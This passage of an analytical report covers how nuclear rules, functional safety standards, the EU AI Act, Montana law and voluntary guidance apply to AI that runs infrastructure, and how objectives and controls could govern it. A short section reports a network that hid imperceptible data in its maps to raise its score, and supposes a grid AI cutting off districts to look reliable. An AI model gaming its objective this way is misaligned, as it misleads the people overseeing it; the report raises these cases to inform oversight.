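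The researchers started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations themselves. To find possible gaps, according to Nuclear Engineering International, they asked whether someone could use AI within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether it gave enough help in evaluating the AI. They then looked for conflicts in the regulations. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, or fewer than one in seven, and sorted these into eight categories.

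| Gap category | The problem for AI |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide refers to an operator or technician doing something that AI could do |
| Special computations | The guide gives too little help in judging a calculation made with AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | The list of systems to test before start-up may leave out AI |
| Habitability conditions under autonomous operations | The guide protects people in a control room that might no longer have any |
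| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people carry out routine checks |
| Software for safety-related uses | The guide suits AI as well as other software, but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | The guide reserves tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | Nobody has settled whether operators should still train on controls that AI runs, or when AI should hand over to them |

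Implied manual actions are the purest case of step 1. A guide might describe an operator confirming a leak and then closing a valve. If the author mentioned the operator only because operators have always closed valves, an AI system could close it instead. But if the author was counting on the operator to notice a false alarm, replacing the person removes a check that the guide never mentions. The wording may be identical in both cases. Periodic testing raises the same difficulty for routine checks and accounts for more guides than any other category.

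Some guides on habitability describe how to keep a control room fit for people during an accident, with clean air, enough oxygen and low radiation. These measures generally also protect the equipment in the room. If AI ran the plant and the control room was empty, an owner could reasonably conclude that guidance on breathable air no longer applied. The owner might then spend less on ventilation, even though the computers in that room had become more important. The researchers suggested that the guidance could focus on protecting equipment instead.

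The researchers found that most requirements in the regulations don't specify a role for people, only that someone or something must complete an action. Most don't specify how to carry out calculations either. The exceptions are emergency core cooling and how easily metal fractures, for which the regulations call for physics-based models. The NRC concluded that its framework was generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though some areas needed clarification.

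That counts against the gap argument, since nuclear power is where one would expect the most rules about qualified people. But two of the three questions are about whether the guides leave room for AI, and a guide can do that simply because its author assumed a trained operator would do the work. Only the third is about whether a regulator could tell a good AI system from a bad one. Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, made a similar distinction in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He thought the regulations were flexible enough to adapt to AI, but found it harder to say how to verify that a system was explainable.

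When NRC staff presented the findings at a public workshop, the companies there mostly described tools that forecast equipment failures, help plan reactor cores or draft documents, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly all of these uses are decision support. One fusion company discussed controlling plasma, which comes closer to AI that acts.

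A working group then considered nine options for dealing with the gaps, listed in the September 2025 slides *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025). Its four least preferred options were new rulemaking, doing nothing, revising the guides one by one, and relying on consensus AI standards. The group preferred new guidance, in forms ranging from a desk guide for inspectors to a single guide covering AI generally. It based this preference on the uses it knew about and the maturity of the technology, so the preference could change as AI takes on more control. It also warned that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

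Seven months later the NRC did propose new rules on autonomous operation, as part of Part 57, a proposed rule for reactor licensing. This follows the agency's policy of regulating AI only when it is used in activities the agency already regulates, rather than as a standalone technology.

### How engineers justify a machine that acts

Engineers have a good answer to the gap argument. Infrastructure has been full of machines that act without permission, such as train brakes, circuit breakers and reactor protection systems, for most of a century. The law relies on the owner's duty of care and on functional safety standards rather than on licensing devices such as circuit breakers. These standards are the engineering rules for showing that a control system will keep a process safe or bring it to a safe state.

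Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes a typical duty on employers, who must run their businesses so as not to expose the public to risk, as far as is reasonably practicable. The duty covers the whole business, so it applies equally whether an employee or a program opens a valve.

The basic international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508. It works roughly as follows for a reservoir that pumps fill every night, where an overflow could wash away the embankment:

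1. Engineers identify the hazard, which is that the pumps keep running when the reservoir is full.
2. They estimate that the ordinary pump controls would let this happen once in ten years.
3. The owner decides that an overflow is tolerable no more than once in 5,000 years.
4. A separate shutdown system must therefore work at least 499 times out of 500, because 5,000 divided by 10 is 500. A failure chance of 1 in 500 falls in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels, which runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.
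5. Engineers write a specification, such as stopping the pumps within ten seconds when the water reaches a certain height. They build the system, trace each requirement to a test and have someone independent assess the work.

The result goes into a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. If the owner later changes the shutdown system, engineers have to work out what the change affects and repeat the relevant steps.

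The reservoir example is close to a real accident. In December 2005, the pumps at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri overfilled its upper reservoir, and the embankment collapsed. The main water-level sensors had come loose and were reading too low, and the backup probes sat too high to stop the pumps in time. No one had decided to overfill the reservoir, but the owner still paid $15 million to settle the federal regulator's case. The fault in the backup probes was also easy to describe, and an inspector could have found it beforehand by comparing their height with the lowest point of the wall.

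### Why learned behaviour is harder to verify

That comparison is possible because the shutdown system has a specification. With a trained model, engineers choose an objective and supply data, and training produces the behaviour. No line of the software corresponds to "stop at this height", so an inspector may have nothing to compare with the wall. Research for Britain's ONR calls the malfunctions of such systems "mysterious" because their workings are opaque, and notes that methods for validating them are still under development.

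Developers usually check a model by holding back some of their data and seeing whether its errors there are similar to its errors in training. This is a sensible test of ordinary performance, but a shutdown system matters in rare emergencies, such as when pumps fail to stop once in ten years, and the held-back data may not include one. The Southwest Research Institute also raised this problem for the NRC, asking whether the data would be sufficient and would represent the full range of a plant's conditions.

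Testing alone can make up for a missing specification only if there is a great deal of it. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time the plant needs it. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is no higher than 1 in 500, engineers need enough tests to bring that chance down to 5 per cent when *p* is exactly 1 in 500:

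(1 − 0.002)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 1,500

The system has to pass all 1,500 tests, and the tests have to resemble real emergencies. To show a failure chance of 1 in 10,000, it would have to pass about 30,000. Strictly, retraining the model would mean starting the tests again. The building-cooling system that Luo and colleagues tested retrained itself every day, which was fine for an office but would be unworkable for a shutdown system justified by such tests.

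Mathematical proof can sometimes establish how an AI system will behave. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions had certain properties for every input in a given range. Each network had only 300 neurons, and the researchers could write the properties they wanted as formulas. An owner could probably do this for a small controller that sets a pump's speed, but it is much less clear what formula would define good judgement in a grid emergency.

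The Southwest Research Institute more modestly suggests a fail-safe design that detects when inputs differ greatly from the training data, spots anomalous outputs and stops errors from spreading. These checks don't show that the model is right, but they would at least provide a reason for the plant to stop relying on it.

### What the standards allow

Current functional safety standards don't ban AI, but they give little guidance on putting it in charge of safety. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against one use of AI, fault correction, at safety integrity level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, covers AI more fully but contains no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those to which engineers can apply existing safety standards as written, those that need extra measures, and those with no known way to meet the standards. It also distinguishes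 AI that performs a safety function from AI that operates alongside one.

*Artificial Intelligence Preparedness* (Dennis, 2025) reports that AI standards from professional societies don't readily address the gaps the NRC found. Nuclear Engineering International says the standards cover ethics, safety and transparency in terms that are hard to turn into practical guidance.

Most owners will therefore do best to keep the AI out of the safety function, as Google did when it put a second set of limits between its AI and the cooling plant. At the reservoir, a trained model could choose when to pump based on the price of electricity, while a conventional shutdown system guarded against overflow. In the safety case, engineers would treat the model as an ordinary controller that sometimes fails. If such a controller wasn't built to safety standards, IEC 61508 already bars engineers from assuming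 that it fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years.

This arrangement answers a large part of the gap argument, but the model's behaviour still matters. Suppose it learns to fill the reservoir almost to the brim because that is profitable, and it triggers the shutdown every month rather than once in ten years. A shutdown system that fails one time in 500 would then allow an overflow about every 42 years, instead of every 5,000 as the owner had planned. The safety case would be wrong even though the shutdown system worked as specified. So the owner has to record how often the AI triggers the shutdown, and a regulator should ask for that number.

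### Where the gap remains

Independent protection needs a danger it can measure, such as a water level or a temperature, and many of the decisions that rules leave to qualified people don't involve one. When an AI agent changes a worn bridge bearing's rating from "poor" to "good", no sensor reading passes a limit. Traffic signals have a device that prevents conflicting green lights, but it wouldn't stop software from sending a stream of lorries past a school while keeping every junction safe. The owner has a duty of care in both cases, but the system can still make a long series of bad choices within its operating limits.

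Some emergency rules also depend on human judgment. Section 50.54 lets an American nuclear plant depart from its licence conditions if that is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate action within the conditions is apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. The rule covers situations that the other rules' writers did not foresee, so a list of thresholds cannot replace the operator. For some plants, Part 53 avoids relying on an operator's judgment by requiring a design that stays safe without human intervention. That may be achievable for a small reactor, but no one can redesign a national grid or a city's railway so that it never needs a person to improvise.

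The gap is also wider in sectors with less supervision in advance. A nuclear operator usually has to satisfy a regulator before a new control system affects safety, but the owner of an office complex can hand its cooling to AI, and a toll-road company can let an AI agent write to its maintenance records, without applying to anyone. The duty of care still covers them, but what counts as reasonable care depends heavily on accepted practice, and there is little of that yet for learned systems. A conscientious owner would struggle to find out how much testing was enough, and so would a court after an accident.

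Hintze and Dunn are therefore right that the law has a gap, but it is narrower than they claimed. For most physical actions, the law already holds an organisation responsible for the result. It lacks an agreed way to establish, before the system goes live, that a trained model's discretion is a fair substitute for a qualified person's. The NRC gives reactor operators a written examination and an operating test, and can revoke their licences. A company that replaced an operator with a model would have to propose its own examination, and the NRC's staff would have to decide whether it was hard enough.

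## What do AI laws require of AI that runs infrastructure?

A law on AI could set an examination for every company, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to doing so. It requires companies to test certain infrastructure systems before selling them, but the companies choose their own pass mark and the rules don't apply until December 2027. In the United States, Montana requires a written policy, and federal agencies mostly offer advice.

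### Traffic lights, but not bridges

The AI Act regulates a system according to its intended purpose. Its Annex III lists purposes that make a system "high-risk", which means companies may sell and use it but must meet extra requirements. Most of these requirements apply to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Fewer apply to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

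Point 2 of Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list is closed, and Samsami points out that it omits buildings, bridges and tunnels, and that "management and operation" doesn't cover design or inspection. So software that rates the cracks in a bridge isn't high-risk, though a civil engineer would probably consider it the most safety-critical program on the project. Railways aren't on the list either, and have their own EU safety legislation.

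The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) qualify this by treating AI that recognises heavy loads on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, because it helps to prevent a collapse. So Samsami is right about AI that inspects a bridge's condition, but AI that monitors the traffic on the bridge can still come under the Act.

The draft is less clear about AI that detects worn parts. It counts this AI as a safety component if skipping the repair could directly cause harm. Yet its examples for roads and gas pipelines put predictive maintenance outside the high-risk category, on the grounds that other safeguards keep working.

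The Commission would also limit point 2 to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, so the same traffic-light software could be high-risk in one city but not in another. Operators don't have to tell suppliers whether they have this status, so the Commission suggests that suppliers could meet the requirements anyway, or that operators could make compliance a condition of their contracts. Point 2 doesn't apply to AI safety components in nuclear power production, because separate treaties and laws cover them.

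A court could still disagree with all of this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What counts as a safety component

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

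In the earlier reservoir example, the trained model times the pumping to save money, so it can be a safety component only if its failure would endanger people. With a conventional shutdown system in place, its failure alone arguably wouldn't endanger anyone. Under the Commission's draft, which predates the new definition, companies should take such backups into account, so the model would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules.

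That sensibly rewards owners for keeping AI out of the safety function. But those rules would then not require them to log how often the model triggers the shutdown, even though the safety case depends on that number.

Read literally, Recital 55 of the EU AI Act would not let the EU regulate an AI system that runs a power grid. The recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description, but an AI system that had replaced a grid's main controls would not, because the grid couldn't run without it.

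The Commission avoids this result for roads by classifying AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. The new definition also helps avoid it, since a failure of the grid's controls would plainly endanger people. Recitals only help courts interpret a law, so a judge would probably give more weight to the definition.

### Advice can be high-risk too

An AI system's classification doesn't depend on whether it advises or acts. In the European Commission's view, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so it can't make the system less than high-risk. The draft lists as high-risk a tool that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water and a real-time translator for conversations between drivers and a transport control centre, though both only give people information. By contrast, an AI decoy that neutralises cyber attacks in real time acts by itself but isn't high-risk, because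 point 2 excludes systems that serve only cybersecurity.

In some borderline cases, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on whether it acts. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while a platform that analyses the same traffic without triggering any changes is not. Google's Green Light, which proposes signal timings to city engineers, would probably not be high-risk.

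Under Article 6(3), a provider can also claim an exemption if its system does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant rules.

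The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. A system that gives a person general background may be preparatory, but one that makes a specific recommendation about the case is not. A program that finds the right page of a switching manual for a grid operator could be exempt. If GridOptions is a safety component, it probably couldn't be exempt, because it offers operators specific plans for relieving an overloaded line.

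Adding a person to approve the output doesn't exempt a system either, which addresses one of Green's complaints about token reviewers. A provider also can't exempt a system that profiles individuals, or a harmless module in a group of AI agents whose combined output materially influences a high-risk decision. But the provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It has to document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

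### What providers and operators have to do

Autonomy matters more under Article 14, on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

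For infrastructure, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each action. A battery controller that sends an instruction every four seconds could comply if its supervisor can follow what it is doing and stop it. But the experiments on automation bias suggest the supervisor might not notice an error in time.

Some systems are also harder to stop than others. A tunnel boring machine can usually stop where it is, but customers still need electricity after someone halts the AI that balances the grid. The Act requires a halt "in a safe state". It mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust, so it doesn't clearly oblige an operator to have another way to keep the service running.

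Providers also have to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, build in automatic logging and test it. The tests must use measures and thresholds that the provider has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. These tests are the Act's closest equivalent to a reactor operator's examination, but providers of infrastructure AI assess their own systems. The Omnibus lists the AI systems that outside assessors may examine, and the only ones from Annex III are biometric.

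Providers register infrastructure systems with national authorities rather than in the EU's public database. There are good security reasons for this, but it means people can't use the database to check whether AI helps run their water supply.

### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk rules in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It left Article 14 and the list of infrastructure in Annex III unchanged.

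The delay happened mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They published one standard for providers of AI systems, on quality management, that October and were still developing the rest. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what effective oversight of a city's traffic lights would involve.

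The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a system is on the market before the rules start, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a supplier that sells its first traffic controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones after the rules start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but private utilities have no such deadline.

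Control systems in infrastructure can stay in place for decades, so a private utility that buys one before the high-risk rules apply might never come under them. The European Parliament and Council didn't specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as changing its design. If it doesn't count, a controller could behave quite differently after ten years of retraining and still be treated as the old system.

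### Machines that go on learning

AI in construction machines comes under a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It has a category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. An example would be a camera system that learns to recognise workers and stops an excavator when a worker comes too close.

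Even a manufacturer that follows published standards must have an independent assessor examine such a component. The excavator's camera therefore gets an outside examination that the AI Act doesn't require for a safety component in a city's water supply.

The Regulation also bars a self-evolving control system from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The system must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

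The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly fits a model that retrains itself every day, as the building-cooling software from DeepMind and Google did. It less clearly fits a model whose training ended before it was sold, although engineers would find the behavior of either about as hard to predict.

The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime to avoid duplicate rules. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's provisions on matters such as data, logs and human oversight. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They don't have to reflect Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. A contractor that hired an autonomous excavator might therefore have no AI-specific duty to put a trained person in charge of it, though ordinary workplace safety law would still apply.

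### Five agents for one bridge

A contractor can, without noticing, buy AI systems that fall into different legal categories in a single purchase. In Samsami's hypothetical bridge repair programme, each of the five agents has a different legal position.

| Agent | Position in Samsami's analysis | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Checks specifications | Transparency duties only | Since 2 August 2026 |
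| Rates the bridge's condition | Outside the EU's high-risk list; US rules require a qualified team leader at the bridge and an engineer in responsible charge | Already |
| Allocates crews and scores subcontractors | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles individuals | From 2 December 2027 |
| Monitors site safety | High-risk for the same reason, and possibly banned if it infers emotions | Ban since 2 February 2025; the rest from 2 December 2027 |
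| Forecasts cost and schedule | No duties under any law reviewed | Not applicable |

A contractor that gave the whole platform a single classification would misclassify four of its five agents. Samsami recommends classifying each function separately before deployment and recording the date and a named owner for each classification.

The example somewhat exaggerates how much the legal duties vary, because Samsami applies both European and American law to the same bridge, which no real contractor would have to do. The AI Act alone imposes no specific duties for either the condition-rating or the forecasting agent.

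The ban also looks less likely to apply than Samsami suggests. The Act prohibits AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and Samsami considers it unresolved whether a company may detect fatigue in an equipment cab. But under recital 18, physical states such as pain and fatigue aren't emotions. The recital's example is detecting tired drivers to prevent accidents. If the safety agent infers only fatigue, a European contractor would face three legal positions rather than five.

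The three cases still can't share a single classification, and none of their classifications depends on whether the agent acts. The crew agent is high-risk even if a site manager approves every allocation, while the condition-rating agent is not high-risk even if it has permission to change the asset register.

The Commission's draft treats linked agents as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together. If the forecasting agent's output determined which workers got shifts, the contractor might therefore have duties for forecasting too.

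### Montana's shutdown requirement

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) required the deployer of an AI system that controlled a critical infrastructure facility, in whole or in part, to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The deployer also needed a plan for running the facility without the AI, and had to test the plan and review it every year. The bill also required deployers to consider the disruption that a shutdown could cause.

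The version the Montana Legislature enacted has no shutdown requirement, test or annual review. The deployer must develop a "reasonable" risk management policy, but only after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. A plan the deployer has prepared under federal requirements also counts. The Act sets no penalty for having no policy. It took effect when the governor signed it in April 2025.

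The duty now applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system designed and deployed to make a "consequential decision" or to be a substantial factor in making one. A system that gives advice could meet that definition, but the duty arises only if the system also at least partly controls a facility. The Act excludes ordinary software, such as calculators and spam filters, and systems with any of four purposes that closely match the EU's Article 6(3) exemptions.

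Montana's law doesn't define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI law used the term for decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. If a Montana court borrowed that meaning, software that opens a dam's gates might not count as critical AI.

Another exclusion covers technology that gives information or recommendations in natural language, if an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content. This would exempt a control-room chatbot. A supplier might argue that it covers an agent that also operates pumps, but operating pumps goes beyond giving information or recommendations.

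Most of Montana's Act concerns the government rather than AI. It bars the government from restricting the private use of computing unless the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The bill's examples of such an interest included ensuring that people could shut down AI in critical infrastructure, but the enacted version mentions only a risk management policy. The examples aren't exhaustive, so the state could still adopt a shutdown rule, but it would have to defend the rule without that example to cite.

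### Guidance for control rooms

The most detailed official advice on AI that acts is voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies. They published it in December 2025 with the FBI and part of the US National Security Agency, as well as agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It covers operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and traffic.

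The agencies treat advice and action differently. If AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the process they already use to approve changes to the plant. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice. They advise owners to limit such control when no human is in the loop, and to decide in advance what would make a person step in, such as a breached safety threshold or a conflicting reading from another sensor. They also advise having a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control, much as Montana's original bill required.

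The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They expect predictive models to be used close to the equipment and language models mostly in the business offices, perhaps on data exported from the plant.

Language models have improved greatly in the year since, which weakens the argument based on false information. But developers usually build some randomness into the models' output, as the agencies note, so a model might respond differently to the same alarm. This randomness is a stronger reason to prefer a conventional shutdown system, whose response an engineer can check by repeating the same input.

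Some of the most practical advice is about contracts and records. Owners should ask suppliers to disclose any sign that a product's AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and to let operators disable AI features. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, so that a utility can tell later whether a person or an agent changed a setting. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct this.

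In the agencies' worked example, a fictional company considers using AI to predict a generator's failure 30 days ahead. The example lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous mistake of missing a failure, which is the kind that concerned the nuclear regulators in their turbine-maintenance example.

In 2026, NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations of every kind, with 72 subcategories of good practice. Profiles adapt it to a particular technology or sector.

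Under the general framework, organisations should already show that a system works in conditions similar to those where they will use it, and consider its operators' proficiency. But the framework doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, as Samsami notes. A profile with a suggested limit on how often an AI controller may trigger a plant's shutdown system would help owners more than another list of good practices. It could also gain some legal weight in Montana, where a deployer may base its policy on any nationally recognised framework.

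In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary guide for all sectors. It recommends that organisations judge an AI agent's risk partly by whether the agent can change data or only read it, and by whether its actions can be reversed. They should then limit the tools and systems the agent can reach, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible step.

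A bridge owner that followed this advice would probably let an agent read inspection reports and draft work orders, but require a person to approve any change to the asset register. The EU's high-risk list doesn't address such changes, because it classifies AI systems by their intended purpose rather than by what they are permitted to do.

The table compares the six instruments. Only the first three are law.

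| Instrument | What it covers | Advice and action | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III point 2 | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity | Mostly the same classification; oversight must suit the degree of autonomy | Testing, logs, risk management and people who can stop the system | 2 December 2027; older systems later or never |
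| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including self-evolving safety components | Concerned mainly with what the machine does | Independent assessment and a defined task and movement space | 20 January 2027; further AI rules by 2 August 2028 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Critical facilities that "critical" AI at least partly controls | Advice alone doesn't trigger the duty | A risk management policy, written after deployment | April 2025 |
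| CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance | AI in operational technology | More caution for AI that acts | Human intervention points and a return to non-AI control | December 2025, voluntary |
| NIST's critical infrastructure profile | AI in critical infrastructure | Not yet settled | Risk management practices for the sector | In preparation, voluntary |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | AI agents in any sector | Higher risk if an agent can change data or act irreversibly | Limits on access, and human approval at important points | January 2026, voluntary |

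## How can an autonomous system's goals and behaviour be regulated?

None of these instruments specifies how a grid controller should weigh clean power against the risk of a power cut, or when a driverless car should give way to the car beside it. Hintze and Dunn propose that regulators influence such choices through the system's objective function and by restricting what the system does once it is running, even if nobody can fully explain its behaviour.

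### The price of a power cut

Suppose an AI system schedules gas-fired power for one hour of the next day. Customers will need 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). Wind will supply 90 MWh with a probability of 0.9, or 60 MWh with a probability of 0.1. The gas plant needs notice, so the system has to fix its output beforehand, at either 10 or 40 MWh. The utility trains the system to maximise the average of this score:

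score = renewable MWh used − *w* × MWh unserved

Unserved energy is demand that the grid fails to meet (a power cut). The weight *w* is the number of renewable MWh the system will give up to avoid one MWh of power cuts.

| Choice | If wind supplies 90 MWh | If wind supplies 60 MWh | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas at 10 | 90 used, none unserved | 60 used, 30 unserved | 87 − 3*w* |
| Gas at 40 | 60 used, 30 wasted | 60 used, none unserved | 60 |

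With 10 MWh of gas, the grid uses 87 MWh of wind on average (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60) and leaves 3 MWh of demand unserved (0.1 × 30). The two scores are equal when 87 − 3*w* = 60, so the system's choice changes at *w* = 9. If *w* is below 9, the system schedules 10 MWh of gas, and customers go without 30 per cent of the power they need one time in ten. If *w* is above 9, the system burns four times as much gas and wastes 30 MWh of wind nine times in ten.

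Even if the system could choose any amount of gas between 10 and 40, it would still pick one of the two extremes. Each extra MWh of gas displaces a MWh of wind nine times in ten and prevents a MWh of power cuts one time in ten. At a weight of 8.9 the system would choose 10, and at 9.1 it would choose 40. A software update that appears only to fine-tune the weight could therefore take a town from frequent power cuts to none.

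Choosing *w* is a political decision, even when a programmer makes it. Engineers can work out what each value would do, but they can't calculate which is right, because that depends on how much people mind power cuts compared with emissions. The people who lose power may also not be the ones who suffer most from a changing climate. The score leaves out the price of gas, and it counts 30 MWh cut from a hospital the same as 30 MWh cut from car chargers.

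Governments already make decisions of this kind. In 2013, British ministers set a reliability standard for electricity that allows supply to fall short for an average of three hours a year. They based it partly on an estimate that customers value avoiding the loss of one MWh at about £17,000. If every hour were like the one in the example, a weight of 8 would cause shortages in about 876 hours a year.

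A regulator could apply such a standard directly to the AI system as a limit on shortages, and leave it to use as much wind as possible within that limit. The public can debate a limit of three hours a year much more easily than a weight of 9. But a limit alone does not reward the system for keeping shortages below three hours, so a weight would still be useful.

Ministers or the energy regulator should set these numbers after public consultation, and the utility should have to show that its system follows them. The worst arrangement would be for a software supplier to choose *w* while tuning its product, because customers wouldn't know that anyone had made a choice. Control-room staff already weigh clean power against reliability without any published number, and their judgements may well differ from one shift to the next. AI could improve on this, since someone has to write the weight down.

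The weight that a grid's AI system gives to avoiding shortages should be public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document what a system is designed to optimise for, but they only have to give this information to the authorities. If the weight were published, a gas company could use it to estimate how much the grid would pay to avoid a shortage, and hold back a power station to raise the price. But regulators already police that sort of withholding, and customers can't object to a trade-off they don't know about.

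### A correct objective can still produce power cuts

Publishing *w* doesn't settle how the system will behave, because the choice also depends on its forecast. If the probability of low wind is *p*, the choice flips at:

*w* = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Suppose the regulator orders a weight of 15. With the true probability of 0.1, the system should schedule 40 MWh of gas. If its forecasting model wrongly puts the probability at 0.05, the threshold rises to 19 and the system schedules 10 MWh. The town still has power cuts, even though the system has the objective the regulator ordered. So the utility should also have to disclose how often its forecasts have been wrong, particularly on calm days.

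Training adds another problem, because it rewards whatever scores well, including methods nobody intended. Hintze and Dunn mention an example from 2017, in which Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler studied a neural network that turned aerial photographs into street maps and then rebuilt the photographs from the maps. Its score depended partly on how closely each rebuilt photograph matched the original. The network encoded details of each photograph in the map, in a pattern too faint for people to see, and used them to rebuild the photograph.

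A similar problem could occur on a power grid. Smart meters may stop reporting when they lose power. If the software records the missing readings as zero demand, cutting off a district removes its unmet demand from the score, and a system that learned to cut off districts would appear very reliable. Engineers could easily correct the error, but only after someone noticed it.

An inspector can also use the formula to test the system without examining the neural network. The inspector can feed it simulated forecasts with different probabilities of low wind and note the probability at which it switches from 10 to 40 MWh of gas. A system that follows a weight of 9 should switch at 0.1. If it doesn't switch until 0.2, its behaviour matches a weight of 4, which means it gives power cuts less than half the weight the utility declared.

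A real controller has far more than two choices, and such a test covers only the situations the inspector thinks to simulate. Regulators therefore also need controls on behaviour that work when the objective is wrong or the system hasn't learned it.

### Five controls on behaviour

The table lists the main controls. A regulator can combine them, and usually should, because they fail in different ways.

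| Control | How it works | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | The system may act only within set conditions and ranges | Lost service outside the limits | Nothing detects that conditions have changed |
| Verified controller | A simple program takes over before the learned one reaches danger | Wide safety margins, and a second controller to build | The proof rests on a false assumption |
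| Manual fallback | Staff take over | Paying and training people who are seldom needed | Staff are too few, too slow or out of practice |
| Staged approval | Each wider use requires evidence from a narrower one | Testing and delay | Rare situations don't arise during the tests |
| Monitoring | The operator records behaviour, and the regulator reviews it | Data, analysts and inspections | Harm comes first, or the records count the wrong thing |

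Limits on actions are the easiest to enforce. If a battery may not charge at more than 3 megawatts, a conventional device can enforce that limit whatever the AI requests. Limits on the conditions in which a system may operate are harder to enforce, because something has to detect those conditions. In May 2026 the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the US vehicle safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. It gave up some journeys in bad weather, but relied less on each car to estimate the depth of the water.

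A verified controller allows the learned system more freedom. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed a version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A learned controller runs the equipment while a separate program checks whether a much simpler, verified controller could still bring it to safety. The simple controller takes over just before it would lose that ability. It may be able to keep the service running, though less efficiently, whereas a shutdown system only stops the equipment.

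For a train, the check is a short calculation. A train travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs 200 metres to stop (20² ÷ 2). Another 30 metres allows for the time it takes to check the train's position and apply the brakes. The learned controller has full control of the train until it is 230 metres from a red signal, and then the simple controller brakes. Engineers can prove that the train will stop before the signal without knowing anything about the neural network.

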